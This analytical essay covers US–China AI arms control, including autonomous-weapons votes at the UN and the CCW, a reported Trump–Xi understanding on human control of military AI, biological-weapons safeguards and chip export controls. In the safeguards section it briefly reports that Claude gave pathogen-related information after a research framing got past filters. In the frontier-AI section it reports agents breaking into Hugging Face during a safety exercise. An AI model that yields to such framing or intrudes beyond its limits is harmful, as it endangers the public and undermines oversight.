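Suppose a war seems near, so speed is worth more. B rises to 5, A to 2 and L to 3. Rushing alone is now worth 3, both rushing is worth −1, and testing alone is worth −7. The same government now faces a prisoner's dilemma, and a non-binding list would probably not restrain it. These numbers are invented, but American policy already allows for this kind of change. The deputy secretary can waive senior reviews in an emergency, and Hegseth, in his memo on counter-drone weapons, treats delay as a danger in itself.

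The cynical reading does not fit events after 2024 especially well. If Washington still wanted to shape other countries' behaviour through norms that required little change from the US, it could have signed the A Coruña principles, which were not binding and overlapped with its own policy. It refused, but continued to require its own military AI to be controllable and well tested. This suggests that American interest in safe conduct has outlasted American interest in international statements about it, although the rewritten directive will be better evidence of how much the safeguards still matter.

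The targeting doctrine gives a better indication of Washington's view of mutual limits on the weapons themselves. It gives two reasons the United States might need completely autonomous systems: the speed of future war and the progress of its adversaries. If China obeyed the same limit, that would weaken the second reason and perhaps part of the first, since war is fast partly because the enemy's machines are fast. But a planner who expects autonomous weapons to win battles even against opponents that lack them would still want to build them.

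## Autonomous weapons at the UN and the Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN for negotiations on rules governing autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists five opponents: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In November, the United States and Russia also resisted binding rules at a Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) conference in Geneva. On the fourth day of that conference, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed with him that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The United States therefore seems to have accepted this limit on military AI in the same week that it resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons.

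### Four years of votes

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the resolutions have gradually asked for more.

| Year | First Committee vote | Main request | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions | A UN report on states' views | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions | Two days of informal talks | Unclear |
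| 2025 | 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions | Completion of the CCW's draft elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | Abstained in the full Assembly |
| 2026 | 163 to 5 | Negotiations | Did not vote against |

China abstained in at least two of the four years from 2023 to 2026. A UN summary lists it as abstaining on the 2023 resolution, and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does the same for the full Assembly's vote of December 2025, which was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. For 2024, Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) gives only the totals. In 2026 China voted in favour, abstained or did not take part.

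Small changes in the vote totals mean little, because some delegations miss one vote and attend the next. In 2024, the number of votes in favour rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the full Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added theirs, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post.

Some governments changed sides. The United States neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained, but it voted against the resolutions of 2025 and 2026. Israel and North Korea abstained in 2023 and later voted against. India voted against the 2023 resolution, but in December 2025 it neither voted against nor abstained.

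By 2025 the United States had a new president, but the resolution had also changed. A government could support a report on states' views and oppose a text that pointed towards negotiations without contradicting itself. The American votes alone can't show which change mattered more.

China's abstentions are harder to interpret, because abstaining let it avoid both opposing a treaty and committing to negotiate one. China wants the CCW to handle the subject, but the 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its work, so this preference probably doesn't fully explain the abstentions. If China's main objection was still that states had not agreed on how to characterise the weapons, an agreed description should have made it more willing to negotiate.

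Fewer governments were probably ready to bind themselves than voted for the resolutions. A General Assembly resolution does not create treaty obligations, and many of the states that voted in favour have few autonomous weapons to give up. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW's draft. Others may have been willing without saying so.

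### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW had already failed to start negotiations at its previous review conference, in December 2021. Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to prevent them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed spending two years on a code of conduct instead, but few countries supported it. Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 countries that wanted new international law, but listed China's support as "on use only".

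In 2023, the parties asked the GGE, their expert group, to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore end up in a binding treaty or in a declaration that binds nobody. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result for governments in September 2026, in a session transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group had agreed on:

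- a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems;
- a statement that the laws of war apply to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, to ensure that armies comply with the law;
- ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that its likely effects can be understood;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

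Whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do and on how precisely people have chosen its targets. On the last day of the talks, according to a UN transcript, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class of target and the weapon selects which objects to attack, the description covers that weapon.

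If an operator sends the loitering munition from the earlier examples to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in a valley, the munition selects the target, so the description applies. If staff have identified a column of twelve tanks and send the munition to attack that column, the description apparently does not apply, even if the munition selects which of the twelve to hit. An army that wanted to avoid future rules might therefore define "formations" broadly.

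The requirement of human control is also flexible. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". The United States praised this part of the text. Russia called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes. All three governments might accept that an officer who programs the munition and releases it is exercising human control.

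Türkiye agreed to the text only after putting its own interpretation on record. It said the elements created no new legal obligations and did not require constant, direct human control over a weapon. It also said that its acceptance of the wording did not acknowledge settled customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. It opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

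The group reached consensus partly by removing text that some governments would not accept. The day before the talks ended, the chair dropped a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

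The final text also left out points that would affect how armies use these weapons. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. France wanted more work on legal reviews of modified weapons and on whether a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission. The United States also listed the review of modified weapons as unfinished. All 128 parties could accept the elements, but that does not show they would accept the same limits on their weapons.

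### What each government wanted next

At the September meeting, Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted to move to negotiations. Switzerland sought a binding instrument, perhaps with non-binding parts. Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that existing law fully applied to these weapons and that the weapons could even reduce the harm done in war. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. India also favoured further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies. It added that countries faced "different security realities".

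The American position was closer to conditional support than the country's votes in New York suggest. The delegation asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and said these exchanges could inform "the elaboration of an instrument". But it did not say the instrument should be binding. ThePrint had reported in March that the United States and Russia were among the countries opposed to new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient.

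In a statement of only a few sentences, China supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped that the conference would agree on a "mutually acceptable mandate". It did not ask for treaty negotiations, although states had now agreed on how to characterise the weapons. This is some evidence that the earlier lack of an agreed description was not its only reason for holding back. However, states had still not agreed on the scope of any rules, which China had also wanted, and the new description is much broader than the five characteristics China would use to identify the weapons to ban.

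### The Review Conference in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres originally wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

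Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. The supporters would have easily won a vote, but under the consensus rule a single objection was enough to stop them. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which led to some formal meetings being cancelled. On the last night, diplomats argued for hours over a handful of words, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

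One disputed word was "negotiate", which some delegations had objected to, according to the conference president, Julien Thoeni (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The parties agreed on a softer verb, which English-language reports give as "develop" or "elaborate".

The compromise gives the expert group two years to produce an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the compromise did not include an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

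This result was close to what the United States had asked for in September. It provides for several years of work on an instrument whose legal form remains undecided, and the verb "elaborate" resembles the American delegation's wording. Russia conceded a little more, because it had wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and the group now has to produce something.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so Russia could have let others negotiate one and then stayed out. It fought over one word anyway, probably because it expected a mandate to negotiate to have consequences. It may have shared the concern that Türkiye had put on record in September, that rules most states accept may come to be seen as binding on everyone. Even without that legal effect, a treaty could make the weapons harder to sell or use without criticism.

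The supporters could also abandon the CCW, as governments did when they negotiated treaties against landmines and cluster munitions elsewhere. That would free them from the veto, but the United States and Russia might well stay away. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned in September against moving the subject to another forum. As long as the supporters want the major military powers to take part, those powers can get concessions by threatening to block a result.

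China was not among the seven sponsors, and the reports of the conference do not name it among the main opponents. It may have been willing to negotiate a narrow ban, or content to let Russia and the United States object. Its silence is compatible with both explanations, because under the consensus rule other states' objections were enough to block agreement.

### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

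Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their understanding in an interview with CNBC. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's name for AI). In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

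Bessent's three phrases describe different limits. The first applies to every military decision in which AI has a role, the second only to major actions, and the third only to the launch of a major operation. He did not say what makes an operation major or what a person has to do to be involved. The table applies each phrase to three imaginary cases.

| Case | People take part in any decision | AI is not autonomous in major actions | People take part in launching major operations |
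|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders a missile strike on another country without anyone's approval | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| An officer releases 500 munitions that choose their own targets | Ruled out if each choice of target counts as a decision | Unclear | Allowed |
| A ship's gun in automatic mode shoots down one incoming missile | Ruled out on a strict reading | Allowed | Allowed |

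All three phrases rule out a war that software starts by itself. They differ on the swarm, the kind of weapon at issue in Geneva. On the last and narrowest reading, the officer only has to order the swarm's release, and its 500 machines can then select whom to kill.

Being "involved" could also mean very little. An officer with ten seconds to accept or reject a strike recommended by software is involved in the decision but has hardly any time to check whether the software is wrong. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wanted to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

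The Chinese account of the meeting is broader and vaguer. According to Global Times (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This wording could apply to civilian uses of AI, such as in chatbots or power stations, as much as to weapons. The account does not mention military operations, and it presents human control as something Xi called for, not as something he and Trump had agreed.

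Bessent's account and the Chinese one don't contradict each other. China's 2025 arms control white paper had already called for human control of weapons systems, so Xi could have agreed to what Bessent described without changing Chinese policy. Beijing may also have preferred not to publicise a military promise, or Bessent may have made a loose conversation sound like a more precise commitment. It isn't possible to tell from the Chinese account which of these explanations is right.

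The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima statement of 2024, which both governments published and which specified which decision people had to control. No written statement includes the Shenzhen understanding, so an American and a Chinese officer who disagreed about whether an operation was major would have no common text to consult.

Bessent's position in the administration adds some uncertainty. He was well placed to know what the presidents discussed, since Mint describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, and he had earlier met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up a dialogue in which each government could warn the other about AI threats. But he runs the Treasury, and the Pentagon would have to turn a promise about military operations into instructions for commanders.

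### Why a government might accept one limit and resist the other

Trump's promise, as Bessent described it, would probably require the United States to give up little. A president has good reasons not to want software to begin a major military operation, whatever China does. It could start an unwanted war, and the president would have to answer for it. On this reading, the issue follows the pattern of harmony, and an oral promise may be enough to provide some reassurance.

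A treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict munitions that armies expect to use in battle. If these weapons create a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier model, a government has reason to refuse a treaty it cannot verify, even if it would prefer that everyone obeyed one.

Russia makes the difference larger. Suppose Washington gives Russia a weight of w and China a weight of 1 − w, and that China would obey a treaty on autonomous weapons but Russia would stay out. In the earlier invented numbers, mutual restraint is worth 0, open competition −3 and falling behind −7. If the United States joined the treaty, it would get 0 with China and −7 against Russia, or −7w overall. If it stayed out and all three countries competed openly, it would get −3.

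Joining is better only if −7w > −3, so w must be less than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A government that worried equally about Russia and China would reject the treaty, even though it would accept the same limits if both rivals obeyed them.

The Shenzhen promise does not depend on Russia in this way. Suppose software that starts major operations has the same payoffs as automated nuclear launch in the earlier table. If China holds back, the United States gets 0 by also holding back and −4 by going ahead. If Russia goes ahead, the United States gets −6 by holding back and −8 by joining in. Holding back is better in both cases, whatever weight Russia is given, so Trump could make this promise to Xi without waiting for Vladimir Putin.

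The model is crude because it adds up the payoffs from the two rivals as if they were separate. An American army that built autonomous weapons because of Russia could also use them against China, and Chinese planners would know that. But the model does show that Washington could want mutual restraint on autonomous weapons and still refuse a treaty that Russia was likely to stay out of.

An oral understanding is also easier to reinterpret as technology changes than a treaty, whose definitions lawyers can cite against a particular weapon. A personal understanding with Xi fits Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" better than rules negotiated among 128 countries would. On this explanation, his administration may object mainly to the forum and might accept a similar limit in a deal with China alone.

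The events of that week fit the sceptical reading just as well, because the United States promised to give up something it did not want while resisting limits on something it wanted. They cannot show whether Washington would accept a limit on something it wanted if China and Russia accepted it too, because nobody credibly offered it such a deal.

A limit that changed what American forces may do would be stronger evidence. For instance, if the United States took Bessent's first phrase literally and required a person to take part in every choice of target, it would have to tighten the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It could follow his third phrase without changing the directive.

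The CCW talks may also provide better evidence by 2028, when the expert group is due to recommend whether its instrument should be binding. The United States will then find it harder to avoid the question by asking for more time, unless Russia objects first.

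## AI-assisted biological weapons

In May 2026, six months before Shenzhen, Bessent described a different aim for talks with Beijing. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", chiefly to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He did not single out biology, and the newest worry at the time was hackers, but a terrorist group that used AI to make a biological weapon would be the kind of user he meant.

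If terrorists released a contagious disease in Shanghai, it could reach Chicago within days. The Chinese and US governments therefore have a common opponent, and neither gains an advantage when the other's safeguards fail. By contrast, either might gain an advantage if the other gave up drones.

Governments might also want biological weapons for themselves, though they have less reason to want them than drones. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that such weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He goes too far in suggesting that almost nobody has ever used one, since Japan's army spread plague in China in the 1940s and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The Soviet Union also kept a large secret programme after promising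 to give up biological weapons. So a government cannot entirely rule out that the threat comes from its rival.

How much AI helps a would-be attacker is uncertain. A 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, a research group, found no clear benefit to novices from using language models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports that SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions, but answering questions is easier than growing a virus. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Anthropic reported in September its first documented cases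 of misuse that could support weapons development, and Google described one user who tried to write a guide. Experts still see a significant barrier between digital tools and real biology, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which cites the Washington Post.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which almost every country has joined, already forbids most of the AI-assisted weapons work that people fear. Its first article bans developing germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban covers viruses designed with AI as well as natural ones. The fourth article requires each member to prevent such work anywhere on its territory, including by private citizens.

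Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for agreements that would ban using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing these weapons, so a new ban would add little. Amodei also asked for common tests of models and stronger verification, which would add more because the convention provides for neither.

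Compliance with the convention is hard to check, partly because living organisms reproduce and die, so inspectors can't compare the amount of material that enters a plant with the amount that leaves, as nuclear and chemical inspectors do (Guthrie, 2025). The same equipment can also make a medicine or a weapon. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, governments are wary of inspections because their laboratories contain proprietary technology, and because a laboratory that violated the convention could remove the evidence before inspectors arrived.

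Governments nevertheless came close to creating an inspection system. In 1993 their experts identified 21 possible measures and judged that some would be useful. Governments then negotiated a binding protocol, but in 2001 the United States refused to support the draft. The talks required consensus, so its refusal ended them. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets.

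The episode shows that the US government valued the secrecy of its laboratories more than a modest check on other governments. It is much weaker evidence about its willingness to cooperate against terrorists, because the protocol was mainly meant to catch violations by states.

### Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification ...". He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that he was reading this part from his prepared text, so the administration had probably approved the idea. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

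AI could do some of this work without anyone entering a laboratory, by comparing the voluntary reports that members of the convention submit on their biological activities with scientific papers, purchases and other public information in many languages. Fluegel says no expert expects AI to solve the verification problem by itself. Guthrie adds that a shared system might leak any secret information used to train it, and that governments may not trust conclusions that nobody can trace to their source.

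False alarms are also a problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the software examines 10,000 laboratories, five of which are secretly making weapons. It flags all five, but also 1 per cent of the innocent ones, or about 100. About 95 per cent of the flagged laboratories are then innocent, and somebody has to visit them to find out which. So even very good software would require the inspections that governments could not agree on in 2001.

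The United States never submitted a paper explaining how its system would work, and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of questions such as "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their reports, flag risky research and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench, he discussed verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

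Fluegel had hoped that the prospect of exporting American AI would keep Trump interested. But in August 2026, American delegates were still questioning the phrase "legally-binding" in a text about verification (Guthrie 2026, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*). The proposal is therefore poor evidence that the United States would now accept a system like the one it rejected.

### What Washington has done at home

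RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) mentions that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes defensive measures against biological threats. The plan would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and would have government experts test frontier models for national security risks. In 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit frontier models for inspection. His administration also issued a policy in July on reviewing dangerous biological research before funding it, and in November it imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

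White House staffing suggests that biosecurity has become a lower priority. About 30 people there worked on it at the end of Biden's term. By August 2026, according to UNN, the White House relied on a handful of people, including a junior fellow without access to classified information and a part-time RAND employee. At times nobody had worked on the subject full-time. Interest revived after new AI models proved able to break into computer networks, and OpenAI briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological threats.

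None of the American measures is conditional on China doing the same, so they are not evidence of a bargain between the two countries. The lack of conditions also suggests that the US government thinks its own safeguards do some good even if a terrorist could turn to a less careful country.

In September 2026, Bessent said that future talks with China could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But at the Security Council that month, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. Washington seems open to discussing this risk with Beijing, but wants each country to make its own rules.

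### What Beijing has said

China asks for stronger verification than the United States does. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism", as Guthrie notes. As long as the United States objects to such a protocol, China can call for one without having to open any laboratories. Its position may still be sincere, but nobody can tell until the United States stops objecting.

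China has also promoted the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Tianjin University wrote them with Johns Hopkins University in the United States and an international network of science academies. In 2022 the United States wanted members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the guidelines. In December 2025 it rejected a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference to them. China replied that an earlier version of the draft had said "endorse" and that it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

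The guidelines are voluntary and would not give either country an advantage in a war. The American delegation's first objection suggests that it did not want to single out a text named after a Chinese city. If so, competition for prestige kept the two governments from agreeing on even a measure that required little of them.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, make and use biological weapons. The 2025 version adds a warning about extremists and terrorists. Both versions are guidance, not law, but they describe much the same danger as American officials do.

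China's biosecurity law, in force since 2021, requires buyers of certain sensitive equipment and biological materials to register, so that the authorities can trace them. The law itself does not specify how companies should check orders for synthetic DNA. Some large suppliers, including Chinese ones, check orders voluntarily as members of an industry consortium.

Beijing has been less specific about cooperation with Washington. After Bessent's remarks in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue exchanges and wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's account does not quote him on biological weapons. Lewis doubts that the two countries see the same threat. In his view, the Cuban Missile Crisis and memories of the Second World War made nuclear agreements possible, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

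### Three safeguards and who pays for them

**Screening DNA orders.** Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code usually has to buy pieces of DNA. The supplier can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. AI design software makes this harder because it can propose dangerous sequences that do not closely resemble any in the database. Suppliers pay staff to investigate suspicious orders, and honest scientists have to wait while they do. A supplier that skips the checks can charge less and deliver faster, so careful companies have a commercial reason to want the same rules abroad.

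Before a model is released, experts can test it by asking questions that would matter to an attacker, or by comparing how well novices do in a laboratory with and without its help. If the model helps too much, its developer can make it refuse such requests or delay the release. Delay costs the developer money. Strict refusals hinder vaccine researchers, while lenient ones can give dangerous information to the wrong user. In one case that Anthropic reported, its model Claude gave a user information because the research was about weakening a pathogen, and the company's filters did not block it. Two governments could share their testing methods, but an attacker could learn what to find out from a detailed list of test questions.

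A model's weights are the numbers that determine its answers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A company that keeps the weights private can watch for suspicious requests and ban users. If it publishes them, others can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. An agreement to control weights could therefore protect only those that companies have not yet published.

The third safeguard is the most likely to divide Washington and Beijing. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have won users around the world by publishing the weights of strong models, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models private. A rule against publishing the most capable models would therefore hurt the Chinese companies more. It would also set back a US goal, since the Action Plan that proposed biosecurity measures also encouraged American companies to publish weights.

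Beijing might reasonably suspect a rule that hurt its companies most. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American arms but not its own, and Chinese officials could expect Washington to try the same with AI. Protecting private model weights from theft raises a similar suspicion. According to TAG24, the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Better security for American models would keep out terrorists, but also Chinese spies, and so protect the American lead.

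The earlier model of the weakest safeguard can show how unequal costs affect a deal. As before, a capable model without safeguards costs each country 10, and protecting its own models costs the United States 1, but suppose that it costs China 6. Let p be the chance that a company in a third country publishes an equally capable model anyway. The two governments can then expect these results:

| | Both protect their models | Neither does |
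|---|---|---|
| United States | −1 − 10p | −10 |
| China | −6 − 10p | −10 |

The United States prefers a deal if p is below 0.9, but China prefers one only if p is below 0.4. If p is 0.5, the deal is worth −6 to the United States and −11 to China. China would therefore refuse it, even though it fears terrorists as much as the United States does. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that sharing an opponent is not enough to produce an agreement.

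Inspections would not solve this problem, because China in the example is deterred by what it would give up under the deal, not by fear that the United States will cheat. The United States could instead reduce what China gives up, for instance by accepting a narrower rule that covers only models that fail a biological test. Or the two governments could persuade other countries with capable AI companies to join, which would reduce p.

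Lewis warns that every additional participant makes agreement harder, and he would keep the UN out of the first discussions. That advice suits limits on weapons that only a few armies have better than it suits limits on AI-assisted biological weapons, because a terrorist can use a model or a DNA supplier from any country that the deal leaves out.

DNA screening may be the easiest of the three for Washington and Beijing to coordinate, because it does not restrict anyone's models and so does not affect the competition to build the most capable AI. It would also protect against attackers who got advice from an older model, a library or a former weapons scientist.

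### Mutual accusations

Each government also suspects the other of being a biological threat. According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department said in its April 2025 compliance report that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military uses and was using AI in it. In his UN speech, Trump blamed the Covid pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" just before he proposed his verification system. Chinese officials have demanded an investigation of Fort Detrick, a US Army laboratory.

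The NTI article argues that competition in AI could make such suspicions worse. American politicians and executives want to keep China from catching up in a technology that some of them say might end humanity. Chinese leaders could take this as a threat and begin to doubt American intentions in biology too. The article draws on Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst of each other and that suspicion on one issue spreads to others. This is conjecture, but some biological research is ambiguous enough to feed such suspicion. A laboratory that studies how a virus could escape a vaccine may be working on a better vaccine or a better weapon, and an outsider can't easily tell which from its software.

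If either government took the suspicion seriously, it would have to consider whether sharing a safeguard or a test might help its rival's army. Both governments would still have an interest in stopping terrorists, but acting on it together would become riskier.

### The working group in Geneva

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, including on verification. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (Guthrie, 2025) reports that about half of the group's draft report had formal agreement when the group missed its target of finishing in 2025. By August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. The group may be further from success than that figure suggests, because the remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes and no paragraph is final until the members adopt the whole report.

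One of these disputes is about whether every verification measure has to be legally binding or whether voluntary ones could also be useful (Guthrie, 2026, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*). Another is about trade, where importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want to make those decisions themselves. An international rule to keep AI models or DNA machines away from dangerous buyers would probably lead to the same disagreement.

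China has not been the main obstacle. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. He reports in *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) that Russia has also prevented the convention's annual meeting from discussing anything of substance for three years in a row. The slow progress is therefore weak evidence of what Washington and Beijing want from each other. The quarrel over the Tianjin guidelines is better evidence because it was directly between them.

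The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have already wondered whether another forum would work better.

The group's chair said in August that AI's use in designing new viruses showed why the work mattered. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen the convention must cover risks from AI. The draft would create a body to advise members on new science, another to organise aid, and a further working group to discuss verification. The science body could study AI, but each government would probably still decide for itself how to test models and screen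 DNA orders.

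## The contest for the most capable AI

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury was working to limit China's computing power while its secretary, Bessent, was arranging an AI dialogue with Beijing. The two policies are compatible as long as the dialogue does not cover the contest for the best models, and so far it has not.

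### The American case for staying ahead

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with his call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It proposes fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to friendly countries and tighter controls on chipmaking tools. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, complain that the plan mentions China only twice. The plan is mostly about making the United States stronger, so the export controls are better evidence that Washington wants to keep China behind.

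Trump has been blunter in his own remarks. Before meeting Xi on 24 September 2026, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*. Two days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also ruled out sharing technology, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". After Shenzhen he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd.

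If Trump was right about China's position, the two governments were in deadlock over frontier AI, since neither wanted a treaty. But a president who wants to keep his lead has reason to say that his rival is content with the situation.

One argument for valuing a lead so highly is that AI may speed up its own development. OpenAI and Anthropic already use their best models to help train the next ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. According to the Los Angeles Times, researchers and industry experts think the first company to master it could gain a lead nobody could close. In the model used earlier, both the advantage of leading (A) and the loss from trailing (L) would then be very large.

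The size of the current US lead over China is uncertain. Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", whereas *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumed about seven months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation, VOA reports. A country that thinks it is about to catch up has less reason to accept a freeze, and its rival has more reason to fear losing the lead during a pause.

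Bessent also defends the American lead as protection. He told CNBC in November that any AI-based attack "that you see" came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A government could accept this argument without wanting to dominate anyone, because better models can find weaknesses in software before attackers do. But Bessent was wrong to attribute the threat only to Chinese models. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Staying ahead of China does not protect the United States from accidents with its own most advanced models.

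### Chips and who may use them

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In October 2022, the US government began restricting exports of the most powerful chips to China, along with the tools to make them. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those too. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" to deny Chinese companies the computing power for frontier models.

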